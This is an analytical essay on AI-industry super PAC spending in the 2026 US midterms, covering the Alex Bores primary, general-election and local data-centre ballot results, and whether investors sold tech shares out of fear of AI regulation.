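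AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million by late September, including money to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs spent $79 million of the industry's money on 68 House and Senate seats. That sum is less than half a day's revenue for Anthropic, so even a small chance of changing a federal law could justify the expense.

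Some of the spending is hard to trace. Sledge (2026) analyzed official election filings for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. A summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

Public First complicates the charge of regulatory capture. Through it, Anthropic paid to elect supporters of rules that would bind Anthropic itself. The company may have done so because it sincerely believes in those rules or because it hopes they would hurt its rivals more. Brockman and Andreessen paid to elect opponents of such rules, which Stigler's theory would also predict.

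### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which is so heavily Democratic that the winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By The Intercept's slightly lower count, spending for and against Bores made up 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending.

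Bores came second to Micah Lasher, which was the result Leading the Future wanted. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted AI rules could choose either man. The side backing Bores spent almost twice as much and still lost, which suggests that neither network could buy the seat. Leading the Future may still have frightened other state legislators, who can't count on $15 million of help if they write an AI law. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

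### The November results

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

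Supporting safe candidates makes a group look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was 91 percent, though most of those wins were predictable.

Cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, but by the morning after the election they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the total shows little about AI.

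Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Lori Trahan (2026), the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, concludes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that "candidates who promised rules on AI won". She cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress.

The election results are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI. Democrats did well across the country, and more AI money went to Republicans. Shortly before the vote, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). If Republicans in close races had only a 30 percent chance of winning that year, a group that backed ten of them would expect seven to lose, whatever voters thought of AI.

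*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) found that most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost in the closest races. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI rules, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Losses in both groups fit a bad year for Republicans better than a reaction to candidates' positions on AI, although the number of races is small.

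Many advertisements didn't mention AI either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement funded by an AI super PAC called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A vote for either man because of these messages didn't express a view on AI.

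Local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on AI's infrastructure. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across 10 states. Campaigners may have chosen places where they expected to win, but the result is still impressive. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped Democrats win several important races.

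Opposing a data centre is different from wanting safer models. A neighbour may worry about electricity prices, water or noise and have no opinion about audits. Local bans also do little to slow AI if companies build in the next county, and would limit compute only if companies ran out of sites.

Politicians may respond to what they believe the election meant, even if they are wrong. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The day after the election, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026) that AI would be the "number-one issue" of the 2028 presidential race. If candidates believe him, they will need positions on AI whether or not the issue decided any race in 2026.

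### Did investors fear regulation?

Technology shares fell after the midterms. One explanation is that investors expected the new Congress to pass rules that would reduce AI companies' profits.

Paperwork and audits cost far too little to explain a noticeable fall in a company's value. The high guess for SB 1047 is $20 million a year. For a company worth $1 trillion, paying that forever is equivalent to paying $400 million today at an interest rate of 5 percent, or 0.04 percent of the company's value. If delayed releases cost it $500 million in profit every year, its value would fall by $10 billion, or 1 percent. Investors who sold because of regulation must therefore have expected rules that would slow companies down, not just require more reporting.

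Share prices also respond only to surprises. If investors already thought a Democratic victory was 80 percent likely and would reduce a company's value by 5 percent, the victory itself should have lowered the share price by only about 1 percent.

Anthropic's share sale is evidence against the explanation. About two weeks after the election, investors paid more than the company had expected, even though almost any frontier AI law would apply to it. One successful sale isn't conclusive, because investors may have thought that Anthropic would cope with strict rules better than its rivals.

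The fall could also have had other causes. A Democratic Congress might raise corporate taxes, and the votes against data centres threatened chip sales even if Congress never passed a safety law. Investors also knew that Trump could veto any AI law until January 2029, which made strict federal rules unlikely in the near future. Researchers could test whether regulation was the main worry by comparing share prices in the first hours after the results. If it was, shares in companies that train frontier models should have fallen further than those of similar technology companies that don't.
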